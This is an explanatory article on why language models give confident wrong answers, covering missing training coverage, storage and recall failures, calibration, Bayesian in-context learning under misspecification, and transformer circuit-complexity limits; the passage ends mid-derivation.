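# Capacity limits in language models and confident errors outside training coverage

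## What can be missing when a language model answers wrongly

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing, and people get answers by having it continue from a question. Some answers are false, and researchers call a fluent, plausible falsehood a hallucination. A wrong answer may come from a gap in the training text or from a rule that the model cannot compute, and a repair that works for one of these causes may not help with the other.

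### From a prompt to an answer

The model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It reads the tokens so far and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one, either the most probable or a random draw in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. For a prompt *x* and an answer made of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₜ, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

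p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer, true or false, and the user normally sees one answer drawn from that distribution.

The model computes these probabilities using numbers called weights. *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* describes how developers set the weights in two stages: pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text collected up to a cutoff date, and fine-tuning, which makes helpful replies more likely. In ordinary use the weights then stay fixed, but the context varies. Context is everything in the prompt that the model reads before it answers, such as instructions, examples and documents. It can supply a fact or narrow a question, but it cannot change the weights or the design of the network.

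*When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) describes a distribution agreement that limits "Trademarks" to the names in an exhibit, while a separate clause requires the distributor to report unauthorized use of the Trademarks. Asked whether the distributor must report a confusingly similar name that the exhibit does not list, GPT-5.6-terra answered wrongly from the clause alone and correctly once the prompt included the definition. On 761 questions about invented vocabularies, the source's definition raised DeepSeek V4 Flash's accuracy from 70% to 97%, whereas a definition that the model wrote from its own prior knowledge raised it only to 71%. The gain therefore came from new information rather than extra text. In real contracts, the definition corrected only about half of the errors. Some of the remaining errors may come from the test itself, because a model drafted the answer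 keys, and when two other models checked 20 of the contract keys, they both supported only 13.

### Five sources of error

**The question is underdetermined.** "Who was the president?" has no single answer without a year. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models 1,000 questions, 575 of which were ambiguous in similar ways. The models nearly always answered directly, and the one that asked for clarification most often did so on only about 5% of the ambiguous questions. Yet most of the models could often identify such questions as ambiguous when asked to. Adding retrieved passages raised accuracy and made clarifying questions even rarer. The models date from the generation of GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, so the rates may not hold for current systems, but newer models still can't determine a missing year from the question. The contract case is borderline because the whole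 contract settles the answer but the clause in the prompt does not.

**Training never covered the fact.** Training coverage is the set of facts, inputs and rules that the training data contained or determined. A model need not have seen a particular sum if its data determined the rules of addition, but no such rules determine a person's birthday. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, to be given only if known. Three attempts produced three dates, 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because he was born in autumn. Invented names are an even clearer case because no text can have covered them. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 made-up species names, with an explicit option to reply "NA". About a third of the responses classified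 the species as if it existed, and the rate ranged from 0.5% to 92% depending on the model. A gap in coverage therefore does not always lead to a false answer, since a model can also decline to answer.

**The weights hold the fact too imprecisely.** A model may not store a fact intact even if the fact was in its training data. *The Cost of Compression* (Wang, Xu and Guo, 2026) studies facts without any pattern, each with ten equally likely answers. Storing one of them exactly takes log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, so a memory of 160 bits has room for about 48. A learner that must store 500 such facts in the same memory has 0.32 bits for each and will get many of them wrong, although it saw them all in training. The paper therefore separates training coverage from effective memory coverage and proves a theorem that splits the total error in the same way. This is a model of the worst case, because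 real facts have patterns that save space.

**The weights hold the fact, but the model does not produce it.** *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) calls this a recall failure and illustrates it with a known asymmetry. A model may correctly say that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail when the question names the club and asks for the band. In an encoding failure, the weights do not hold the fact in usable form, either because training never covered it or because storage ran short. Scoring answers only as right or wrong does not distinguish the two failures, but their remedies differ. Encoding failures call for more data or a larger model. For recall failures, the paper points to further training on how to use stored facts and to letting the model write out intermediate reasoning first. Its profiles of current models suggest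 that recall is now the larger problem.

**The model cannot represent the rule.** A mechanism class is a family of rules that could generate the answers, such as all linear functions or all sorting procedures. Some models cannot compute any rule in the class they need. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with the trigram model, an older kind of language model that predicts each word from the two before it. The prompts "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model must give "her mind" the same probability *q* after each. Its probability of error is 1 − *q* after "She" and at least *q* after "He", so the average is at least one half for any *q*. More training text would not help, and neither would a grammar lesson before the sentence, because the model uses only the last two words.

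The boundary is harder to draw with modern models. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The correct answer is 1. The model receives the word as chunks such as "EEP" and "SEE", not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word and counted correctly. Kalai and colleagues therefore distinguish a family of models that cannot express a rule from one that can but whose trained member fits it badly, although the two failures look alike from the outside.

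All five sources can in fact produce the same wrong output. Suppose that a model gives a wrong birthday for a minor politician.

| Source of error | How it could produce the wrong date | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Underdetermined question | Two politicians share the name | A clarifying question |
| Fact outside training coverage | No training text gave the date | A document that gives it |
| Imprecise storage | Training text gave the date, but the weights kept too little of it | More storage, or a document |
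| Failed recall | The model completes the date inside a biography but not in reply to a quiz question | Better recall, or a document |
| Rule outside the model's reach | The user wants the date in another calendar, and the model cannot do the conversion | A different model, or a calendar tool |

Adding a document that contains the date to the prompt corrects the answer in all three middle cases. This shows that the model lacked information, but not whether training omitted the fact, the model stored it imprecisely or the model failed to recall it. In the calendar case, the answer stays wrong even though the ordinary date is in the prompt. A capability gap is a failure that remains when the context holds all the information needed, because the model cannot carry out the required operation. However, a model may also miss information in the prompt because the prompt is crowded. When Wang and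 colleagues filled prompts with more and more facts and asked about one near the middle, errors rose.

Other classifications are coarser. *KLEAR* (2026), an evaluation project for Korean, sorts 5,808 wrong responses into knowledge failures, application failures (the model had the knowledge but misapplied it) and a remainder of invalid outputs and defective questions. *KnowledgeBerg* (2026) reports hand-assigned labels for 100 errors by Gemini 3 Flash: 42% involved missing or incorrect facts, 17% a failure to use the relevant knowledge, and 38% a wrong operation such as a miscount. An application failure does not by itself show that a model lacks a capability, since a model that can count may still miscount.

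Besides these five sources of error, Kalai and colleagues list falsehoods that a model copies from its training text, prompts that differ sharply from anything in that text, and problems, such as decryption, that no feasible computation can solve.

### Retrieval and capacity, two ambiguous words

"Retrieval" can mean recall, in which the model produces a fact from its weights, or search, in which an outside system finds documents and places them in the prompt. Calderon and colleagues measure recall, so they give the model no external tools. Search fails when the system does not deliver the document that holds the answer. In Wu and Xiao's contract experiments, the retrieved passages included the relevant definition in only 29% to 44% of cases. A larger or better-trained model would not have added the definition to those passages. "Retrieval failure" can refer to either kind of failure, so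 anyone diagnosing an error has to specify which one they mean.

"Capacity" also has two meanings. Storage capacity is the amount of unrelated factual information that the weights can hold, measured in bits. Representational capacity is the set of rules that a model can compute, given its architecture and trained weights. A system can have much of one and little of the other. With an enormous table of word triples, the trigram model would have a great deal of storage but still would not connect "She" with "her mind". A small program that converts calendars can compute the conversion rule perfectly without storing any birthdays.

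### Confidence, calibration and chance

If a wrong answer looks the same in all five cases, the model's confidence might still indicate the cause, or at least that the answer may be wrong. Confidence here is a measurement and implies nothing about feelings. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) sorts the ways to measure it into three groups.

Token probability comes directly from the product above. Since longer answers multiply more factors, researchers often take the geometric mean, p(y | x)^(1/T) for an answer of T tokens. The result depends heavily on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held the answers of five open models fixed and changed only that text. The average score was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers.

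One can measure agreement across repeated samples without access to the model's probabilities, for example by asking the same question ten times and counting how often the model gives the same answer. For free text, semantic entropy, described in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), first groups answers that mean the same thing, so that "Paris" and "It is Paris" count as agreement. But a model can consistently give a wrong answer. DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of Wu and Xiao's 761 questions wrong at the first attempt, and on 93 of those it repeated its wrong answer in all ten further samples.

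Stated confidence is the confidence a model reports when prompted for it, such as "I am 80% sure". Users can see it, whereas token probabilities are usually hidden. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, warn against treating different confidence signals as interchangeable, because a model can have sound token probabilities and misleading stated confidence, or the reverse. A confident error is a wrong answer that the model assigns high probability or states without reservation.

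A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy across many answers, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. Calibration is separate from accuracy, and it doesn't guarantee that confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. A model that reports 70% confidence every time and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same for both. Researchers measure how well confidence separates them with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means none. On questions about familiar words with a special local meaning, DeepSeek V4 Flash's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.46, slightly worse than chance. Developers seldom publish such figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the reports for nine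 recent model families and found no calibration results.

Chance level is the accuracy of guessing without information. With *K* equally likely answers, it is 1/*K*, or 25% for four options and about 0.3% for a birthday. Ignorance alone need not produce confident errors. A model with no relevant information that gives each of four options 25% is wrong three times in four but still perfectly calibrated. However, common scoring rules discourage models from saying that they are uncertain. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, point to a factual test on which OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher on accuracy than GPT-5-mini, which often declined to answer and received no credit for doing so.

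Even well-calibrated confidence would not reveal the cause of an error. Confidence can be low because the question is ambiguous, which more knowledge will not resolve, or because the model lacks a fact that a document would supply. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that standard calibration measures do not distinguish between these cases.

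## Why more examples in the prompt cannot add a missing class of rules

Users often try to correct a model by putting worked examples in the prompt. Given "2 → 4" and "3 → 6", a model will usually complete "5 →" with 10, even though no one stated the doubling rule and the model's weights have not changed. Researchers call this in-context learning. Statistical theory explains why a few examples can be enough and why in some cases no number of examples will be enough.

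### In-context learning as updating over rules

A common theoretical account treats the model as a learner that weighs up rules it already has. Before the first example, each rule θ has a prior weight π(θ), which reflects how often the pretraining data followed that rule. Each example then multiplies the weight by the probability that the rule gives to that example:

π(θ | D) ∝ π(θ) × p(y₁ | x₁, θ) × … × p(yₙ | xₙ, θ)

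Here D is the set of *n* examples, and the updated weights are the posterior. The learner predicts by averaging the predictions of all its rules, weighted by the posterior.

Suppose a learner has three equally weighted rules: add 2, double, and square. The example "2 → 4" fits all three, so the weights stay equal. "3 → 6" fits only doubling. Now suppose the true rule is "triple and subtract 2", which the learner lacks, and the learner assumes normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. The examples are 2 → 4, 3 → 7 and 4 → 10. Doubling misses by 0, 1 and 2, which is closer overall than the other two rules, and after three examples the odds for doubling over adding 2 are about 1,800 to 1. Each example multiplies a rule's weight by the likelihood of that example under the rule, so the true rule's weight, which started at zero, stays at zero.

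*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes in-context learning as amortized Bayesian inference, in which pretraining does the work of inference once and the network then approximates, in a single computation, the answer that Bayes' rule would give. The network does this without keeping a list of rules and weights. Its answer still depends on the assumptions built into the mixture of pretraining tasks. Researchers disagree about what transformers do internally, and *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) lists gradient descent and selection among algorithms as rival accounts. The Bayesian predictor is still a useful reference point because it has the lowest average loss on tasks from the pretraining mixture, whatever mechanism a network uses to approach it.

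### What a longer prompt reduces

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (Wakayama and Suzuki, 2026) makes this precise for numerical prediction. A random process generates each prompt by picking a family of functions, such as linear functions, then one function *f* from that family, and then noisy examples of *f*. The model M reads *k* examples and a new input *x*. Its risk is the expected squared distance between its prediction and the true value *f*(*x*), averaged over context lengths.

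The ideal prediction, M_Bayes, is the posterior mean of *f*(*x*). For any given context and input, the expected squared error splits into two parts:

E[(f(x) − M)²] = (M − M_Bayes)² + Var(f(x))

The expectation and variance run over the functions still plausible after the examples. The cross term vanishes because *f*(*x*) averages to M_Bayes. Averaging over all contexts gives the identity

in-context risk = Bayes gap + posterior variance

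The Bayes gap is the distance between the trained model and the ideal predictor. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that even the ideal predictor has after seeing a finite context, and it does not depend on the trained model.

A longer context reduces the posterior variance on average. If the unknown function is a constant with prior variance 1 and each example has noise variance 1, the posterior variance after *k* examples is 1/(*k* + 1), which is 0.1 after nine examples and 0.01 after 99. If the trained model always predicts 0.2 above the ideal value, the Bayes gap adds 0.04 in both cases, so the total risk falls from 0.14 to 0.05 but can never go below 0.04. Closing the gap requires a better architecture or more pretraining. For a simplified transformer that averages its examples, Wakayama and Suzuki prove an upper bound on the gap that falls as the number and length of pretraining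 prompts grow. They argue that, because large language models are pretrained on so much data, posterior variance is essentially the only risk left.

The identity implies that longer prompts would fix nearly every remaining error, but only if the tasks at test time come from the same mixture as the tasks in pretraining. Wakayama and Suzuki also prove a theorem about distribution shift, but it allows only the inputs to change, not the distribution of tasks, so neither result covers a rule that the mixture never contained.

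Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, derive a decomposition that does. Prior-data fitted networks learn from synthetic tables and then make predictions for a new table from the rows in their context. Since their developers write the program that generates the synthetic tables, the prior is explicit. A share λ of the tasks met in use lies within reach of that prior, and the prior gives the remaining tasks probability zero. Relative to an oracle that knows each task, the excess risk is

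coverage + λ × (amortization + context + transport) + (1 − λ) × off-support

The amortization and context terms correspond to the Bayes gap and the posterior variance, although the loss here is logarithmic. The transport term corrects for real use that favours tasks on which the network does unusually well or badly. The coverage term is a penalty that does not depend on the network and is zero only when the prior can express every task met in use. The off-support term compares the network's loss on tasks the prior cannot express with that of the nearest task it can express. This term can be negative because a network sometimes generalizes beyond its prior. Nobody has yet measured the coverage, transport and off-support terms for these networks.

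### When the true rule has no prior weight

Statisticians call a model misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that produced the data. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior of a misspecified model still concentrates on a limited set of parameter values as data accumulate. That set contains only the true value when the model is correct, but it may contain several values when the model is misspecified, and the posterior need not settle on any of them.

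Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, describe where the posterior goes and how fast. It concentrates on the distributions within the prior's support that are closest to the truth, where closeness means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL(P₀ ‖ P) = E₀[log p₀(X) − log p(X)]

This is how much higher the log probability of the data is under the true distribution P₀ than under the candidate P, averaged over data from P₀. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

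A comparison of two wrong rules, A and B, explains the result. After *n* examples, the logarithm of the odds for A over B is the prior log odds plus a sum with one term per example. On average, that sum grows as

n × [KL(P₀ ‖ B) − KL(P₀ ‖ A)]

If rule A is closer to the truth than the other rule by 0.1 per example, 100 examples multiply the odds of A by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The posterior only compares the rules with each other, so the learner can become almost certain of A by ruling out a worse alternative, even when both rules are far from the truth. Its error stops falling once it reaches the distance between the truth and the best available rule.

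The theorem's usual requirement is that the prior put weight around the closest distribution, but *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) uses examples to show that this is not enough on its own. Kleijn and van der Vaart also limit how complex the class of candidates may be. In a continuous family of rules, each single rule has probability zero, so "no prior weight" has to refer to whether the prior gives weight to rules arbitrarily close to the true one.

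### A straight-line learner and a curve

In regression with normally distributed errors, the closest rule is the one with the smallest mean squared distance from the true function. For example, suppose a learner can represent only straight lines, y = a + bx, plus normal noise. The true rule is y = x² with no noise, and the inputs are uniform between −1 and 1.

The averages needed are E[x] = 0, E[x²] = 1/3, E[x³] = 0 and E[x⁴] = 1/5. The best slope is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x:

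b = (E[x³] − E[x]E[x²]) / (1/3) = 0

With a slope of zero, the best intercept is the average of x², so a = 1/3. The best line is flat, and its mean squared error is the variance of x²:

E[x⁴] − (E[x²])² = 1/5 − 1/9 = 4/45 ≈ 0.089

This is the error floor, and a thousand or a million more examples would not lower it. The learner can represent the scatter around its line only as noise, with a standard deviation of √(4/45), or about 0.30.

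At x = 2 the line predicts 0.33, but the true value is 4. The table shows how the learner's uncertainty at x = 2 changes as the number of examples, n, grows. The calculation starts from a flat prior over lines and sets the fitted line and the noise level σ to their long-run values. The intercept then has variance σ²/n and the slope has variance 3σ²/n, so the line's height at x = 2 has variance 13σ²/n.

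| Examples | Uncertainty about the line's height at x = 2 | Same, with noise included | Size of the miss, in the learner's own standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 8.1 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 11.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.034 | 0.30 | 12.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.011 | 0.30 | 12.3 |

The miss is 3.67 in every row. Additional examples only make the learner surer of the wrong value.

Besides having no correct line to choose, the learner is overconfident about which line is best. Kleijn and van der Vaart, in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, prove that Bayesian credible sets are not valid confidence sets when the model is misspecified. Here, the learner computes a variance of 0.267/n for its slope, but the fitted slope actually varies from sample to sample with variance 0.419/n. In large samples, its 95% interval therefore contains the best slope only about 88% of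 the time.

A routine calibration check inside the original range would still find little wrong. The learner's line, plus or minus two of its standard deviations, covers about 96% of the points between −1 and 1, close to the 95% that a normal distribution implies. The severe errors appear only outside the range, where the check has no data.

A richer class of rules reduces the lowest achievable error but does not necessarily make the learner safer. Suppose the learner can also use lines with a bend at zero. The best of these is |x| − 1/6, with a mean squared error of 1/180, a sixteenth of the earlier value. At x = 2 it predicts 1.83, which is closer to 4 than before. But the smaller error on familiar inputs has also reduced the learner's standard deviation to 0.075, so it is overconfident at x = 2, where its prediction is now off by 29 standard deviations.

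### The warning in the residuals

The straight-line learner had evidence that something was wrong. Its best line is flat at the average of y, so it explains none of the variation. The residuals, the differences between the observed values and the line, are negative whenever x is between −0.58 and 0.58 and positive everywhere else, whereas real noise would mix the signs. A repeated input would produce exactly the same output, which is hard to reconcile with noise of 0.30. If the learner had been given a noise level of 0.10 in advance, the residuals would be three times larger than expected.

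One bad prediction does not show that the learner lacks the right class of rules. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?*, separate surprise from structural evidence. Surprise is the negative log probability of the latest observation, and it can be high after one freak event even when the learner has the right class. Structural evidence compares the best rule in the class with a catch-all predictor that follows no rule and only counts the outputs seen at each input. This evidence grows in proportion to the number of examples if the class is inadequate, but has at most a 1% chance of ever exceeding log 100 (about 4.6) if the class is adequate. In the curve example, a record of the average y in each tenth of the range would soon predict better than any line.

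This kind of test can show that the current class of rules is inadequate, but it does not supply a better one. A catch-all predictor that has recorded averages only for x between −1 and 1 cannot predict the value at x = 2. The decision to search for a richer class is separate and depends on how much effort the search would take and how many predictions remain.

Small language models handle that decision badly. Li and colleagues gave them sequences of binary labels. A threshold rule, which gives label 1 to every input above some point, fitted most of the observations, but an interval rule fitted all of them. The models could choose "expand" to get a predictor that included intervals, at a set price. Ten of thirteen model versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters never chose "expand" at the points where the optimal policy would have. Yet at 53% to 65% of those points, the same models' label predictions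 had moved toward the interval rule. They moved in the way expected of a learner that has no interval rules and explains the anomalies by shifting its threshold. The team also tested three models with the expected gain stated in the prompt and room to reason at length, and all three weighed the gain sensibly against the price. When the prompt left out the gain, only one model finished its reasoning, and it did not work out the gain from the observations. These results come from small models in an artificial task, so they are weak evidence about the largest current systems. They do show that observations that don't fit a model's current rule can change its predictions without changing its decisions.

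A developer might instead add a separate uncertainty estimator, for instance by training several learners and distrusting predictions on which they disagree. This fails for the straight-line learner. Learners trained on separate samples of 10,000 examples would give predictions at x = 2 with a standard deviation of about 0.013, so they would agree almost perfectly on the wrong answer. The mathematics in Hülskamp and colleagues shows more generally that disagreement between networks reveals only the part of the error that differs between them, not the part they share.

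An alarm based on distance from the training data would go off at x = 2 for every learner. But a learner correctly built to assume that the rule is a noiseless quadratic can compute the value at x = 2 exactly from any three distinct points, so it need not abstain. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) concludes more generally that what data determine always depends on a class of hypotheses, so an estimator added afterwards cannot supply limits that the class lacks.

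### Where more examples do help

All of this depends on the true rule having a prior weight of exactly zero. Suppose instead that the learner gives y = x² one millionth of its prior weight and the flat line at 1/3 nearly all the rest, with the same noise level of 0.30 for both. Each example shifts the log odds toward the curve by 0.5 on average. The curve starts behind by log(1,000,000), or 13.8, so it becomes as probable as the line after about 28 examples. After 60 examples, the odds in its favour are around ten million to one, and the prediction at x = 2 has risen from 0.33 to 4.

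The learner's probability for any sequence of outputs is at least the true rule's probability times the rule's prior weight, π. The learner's total log loss over all examples therefore exceeds the true rule's by at most log(1/π). For a weight of one in a million, that is about 20 bits, or 0.2 bits per example over 100 examples. The bound grows only slowly as the weight shrinks, but it is infinite when the weight is zero.

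Wakayama and Suzuki prove a similar result for families of functions. If each example favours the true family on average, the error due to uncertainty about the family falls exponentially with the number of examples. The remaining error is at most the error from learning the particular function within that family. A test with a few examples therefore mainly measures whether the model can identify the family, while longer prompts measure how well it learns the function within it.

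Examples can compensate for an instruction that the model misinterprets. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of an Indian English speaker who writes "please revert with the numbers" to ask for a reply, whereas coding data mostly use "revert" to mean "undo". If the model represents the task of replying, each consistent example adds evidence for that task, while the misleading word counts against it only once. In the paper's theory, this holds even if pretraining never paired the word with the task, provided that the model's behaviour on the unfamiliar prompt stays close to a specified reference predictor. If every example has its own unfamiliar label, the misleading evidence can also accumulate, and more examples may not help.

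The analysis by Tong and colleagues also allows a way around a missing rule. A model that has not seen a long task as a whole may still be able to do each of its parts, such as extracting a field from a record, transforming it and checking the result. Given a plan, it can carry out these familiar steps one by one without having to select the complete task. Errors add up, though, and a single poorly supported step can spoil the result. The model also needs a source for the plan, and Tong and colleagues study only the execution of a given plan. Writing out intermediate steps can work in a similar way.

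Often the model lacks only a fact, and then the argument about rules does not apply. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (2026) compared a model's answers with and without the relevant passage for 400 contexts. Without the passage, the model consistently gave the same wrong answer in 41 contexts and gave varied answers in 175, and with the passage it answered correctly in all of these. A consistent wrong answer is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks a rule.

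### Why "cannot represent" has to be inferred

The definition of the straight-line learner includes its list of rules, but no such list exists for a language model. A model's developers know roughly which text went into pretraining, but not which rules the trained network can apply. The network may fail to learn a rule in its data, or it may generalize to a rule that was not there, which is why the off-support term of Hülskamp and colleagues can be negative. A rule outside training coverage has zero weight in the training mixture, so the ideal Bayesian predictor for that mixture could never settle on it, but the network may still have the capacity to represent it.

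A researcher might look for an error floor by adding examples until the model stops improving, but this plateau has several possible causes. The rule may be missing, or the model may represent it but apply it poorly, which is a Bayes gap. The outputs may be noisy, or the prompt may have become too long for the model to use all its examples. A plateau with patterned residuals is stronger evidence against the rule the model is applying, because noise would not produce the pattern. However, the model may either lack the right rule or have it and not have selected it. Post-training can make these two cases harder to tell apart. When Li and colleagues post-trained a small transformer on data without interval rules, its behaviour implied a prior weight of about one in 25 million for those rules, yet a few hundred steps of the original training restored them.

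Defenders of large models can reply that pretraining on a broad sample of human writing includes mathematics, program code and descriptions of many procedures, so perhaps very few classes of rules end up with no weight. If so, the theorem on misspecification is correct but seldom relevant, and a sufficiently long prompt will usually bring out the right rule. The logarithmic bound supports this reply, since a model needs few examples to identify even a very rare rule when each example is informative.

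The reply is strongest for rules that are rare but recognizable. It is weaker when the examples barely distinguish the right rule from a familiar one, because each example then provides little evidence and a prompt has a limited length. Tong and colleagues also note that an instruction with a tiny but positive probability may occur too rarely in a finite body of text for the model to learn what it means, and the same reasoning applies to a rule. Azizian and Hasan (2026) find in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* that pretraining distributions with more weight on unusual tasks help a model pick the right task when conditions change, but make it generalize worse when training data are limited.

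The reply also concerns only what the data contain. More varied text cannot teach a model a rule that no setting of its weights can compute, and the trigram model had this problem. Whether modern language models have such limits depends on their architecture and how much computation they perform before each token.

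## What a network can compute in one pass, and what written-out steps add

The ideal learner in the Bayesian theory above is limited only by its evidence. It can do unlimited calculation, so it can compare any number of rules and apply the best one to any input. A real network does a limited amount of calculation before producing each token, and a second kind of impossibility proof starts from that limit. In these proofs the prompt already determines the answer, so more facts or examples would not help.

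### Constant-depth circuits

Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads. For every token, a head scores the other tokens for relevance and averages their vectors, weighted by those scores. A small network then processes each token's vector separately. A longer prompt gives each layer more vectors to process in parallel, but it does not add layers. The number of steps the model can carry out in sequence in one pass, each using the result of the one before, is therefore fixed in advance.

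Complexity theorists describe this kind of computation with threshold circuits. A threshold gate reads zeros and ones and outputs 1 if the number of ones is at least, or at most, a set limit. For example, a gate with a limit of at most three ones outputs 0 on 110011, which has four. The depth of a circuit is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. The class TC0 contains the problems that threshold circuits can solve when, as inputs grow, the depth stays constant and the number of gates grows no faster than a polynomial in the input length. Deciding a majority vote is in TC0 because a single gate can read all the votes at once.

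*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proves that one pass through a transformer can solve only problems in TC0, assuming that the numbers inside the network have about log *n* bits of precision for a prompt of *n* tokens. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) outlines the usual argument. A few levels of gates can reproduce the averages that one layer computes, so a fixed number of layers gives a circuit of fixed depth.

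A single pass therefore cannot solve any problem outside TC0 exactly at every input size. Merrill and Sabharwal list several problems that are likely outside TC0, including solving systems of linear equations and checking whether a set of if–then rules is consistent, but nobody has proved that they are. Both are among the hardest problems in P, the class of problems that computers can solve in polynomial time, and Kolaitis and Sengupta note that TC0 and P could still turn out to be the same class. Most theorists expect the two classes to differ, and the impossibility results for these two problems depend on that assumption.

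One limit needs no such assumption. If precision stays fixed while the prompt grows, transformers that read the whole input at once can compute only functions in AC0, a smaller class without threshold gates. Majority voting is proven to be outside AC0. With fixed precision, an attention head cannot spread its attention evenly over an input that keeps growing. Real networks do use fixed precision, usually 16 or 32 bits, but this limit also concerns inputs that grow without bound.

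Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that transformers have this limitation because the calculations within a layer run in parallel. The same parallelism makes it practical to train transformers on huge amounts of text, and any equally parallel design would probably have similar limits.

### Why one layer cannot find a grandmother

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proves a quantitative limit without relying on a conjecture. Suppose a prompt lists the mothers of *n* children, then the mothers of those women, and asks for the mother of John's mother. This is function composition, in which the output of one lookup is the input to the next.

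The proof replaces the network with three people. Grace has the list of the children's mothers, Faye has the list of the women's mothers, and Xavier has the question. Grace and Faye can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace needs to send only one name, Helen. Faye does not know that Helen is the woman in question, so she has to describe her entire list. That takes *n* log₂ *n* bits, because each of the *n* entries could be any of *n* names.

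In a single attention layer, Faye's part of the prompt can send only a short message. Each head computes a weighted average, and the tokens in Faye's list contribute *d* numbers to its numerator and one number to its denominator, where *d* is the size of the head's output. With *H* heads and *p* bits per number, the message has H(d + 1)p bits. If

H(d + 1)p < n log₂ n

then at least two different lists produce the same message. The layer gives the same answer for both lists, and for at least one woman that answer must be wrong on one of them. If the shortfall is *R* bits, the probability of error over random lists and questions is at least R/(3n log₂ n).

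For instance, with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the message has 66,048 bits. The limit starts at about 5,300 names, and with 10,000 names the layer must get at least 17% of questions wrong. The lists also have to be irregular, because if every woman had the same mother, Faye could describe her list in a few bits.

The layer performs all its lookups at once, so it would have to search Faye's list for Helen before the lookup that identifies Helen as John's mother has finished. Peng and colleagues point out that the same argument applies even to a single lookup if the prompt ends with "where was Einstein born?" and the answer must appear at the last token, because that token does not carry Einstein's name before the layer runs.

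A second layer removes the obstacle for grandmothers, since the network can find Helen in one layer and her mother in the next. Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extend the argument to deeper networks. In their hardest prompts, the function to apply last comes first. Tokens can draw only on earlier tokens, so those that describe the last function cannot receive the intermediate results. A network with *L* layers fails to compose *L* such functions when

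Hdp ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where *n* is now the length of the prompt, whereas a small network with *L* + 1 layers succeeds. This proof also needs no conjecture, but the condition is extreme. For the network in the example above, Hdp is 65,536, so with just two layers the prompt would need more than 10^1,200 tokens. The theorem establishes that depth and width are not interchangeable, but it cannot explain a failure on any prompt that a person could write.

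Reachability is the problem of deciding whether a chain of links leads from one point to another, such as from a person to an ancestor through either parent and over any number of generations. Peng and colleagues also show that transformers with any fixed number of layers cannot solve this problem for all input sizes in a single pass unless L equals NL. L and NL are two classes of problems that need very little memory, and most theorists believe they differ.

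### From generating answers to judging them

The circuit results rule out a perfect solution but do not give an error rate. Kalai and colleagues obtain error rates by relating the task of producing a valid answer to the task of judging whether a given answer is valid.

The judging task pairs prompts with candidate answers. Half the pairs contain valid answers, and the other half contain errors chosen uniformly at random. Any language model can act as the judge by accepting an answer when the probability it assigns to that answer is above some threshold. In the general theorem, the rate at which a model generates errors is at least twice its misclassification rate as a judge, minus two corrections. One correction is the ratio of valid to invalid answers per prompt, which is tiny for something like a birthday. The other measures miscalibration at the threshold and is usually small after pretraining.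 For facts that follow no pattern, the theorem leads to a lower bound on the error rate based on how many facts appear only once in training.

When every prompt has exactly one valid answer and "I don't know" is not an option, the corrections disappear. Suppose that there are *C* options and the model gives a wrong one with probability *e*. Pick a threshold at random between 0 and 1. The chance that the judge accepts an option is then exactly the model's probability for that option. The judge therefore rejects the valid answer with probability *e* and accepts a randomly chosen wrong one with probability e/(C − 1). Each case makes up half the test, so the average misclassification rate is

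½ × [e + e/(C − 1)] = e × C / (2(C − 1))

Let opt be the lowest misclassification rate that any weights and any threshold can achieve within a family of models. The average cannot be lower than opt, so rearranging gives the theorem:

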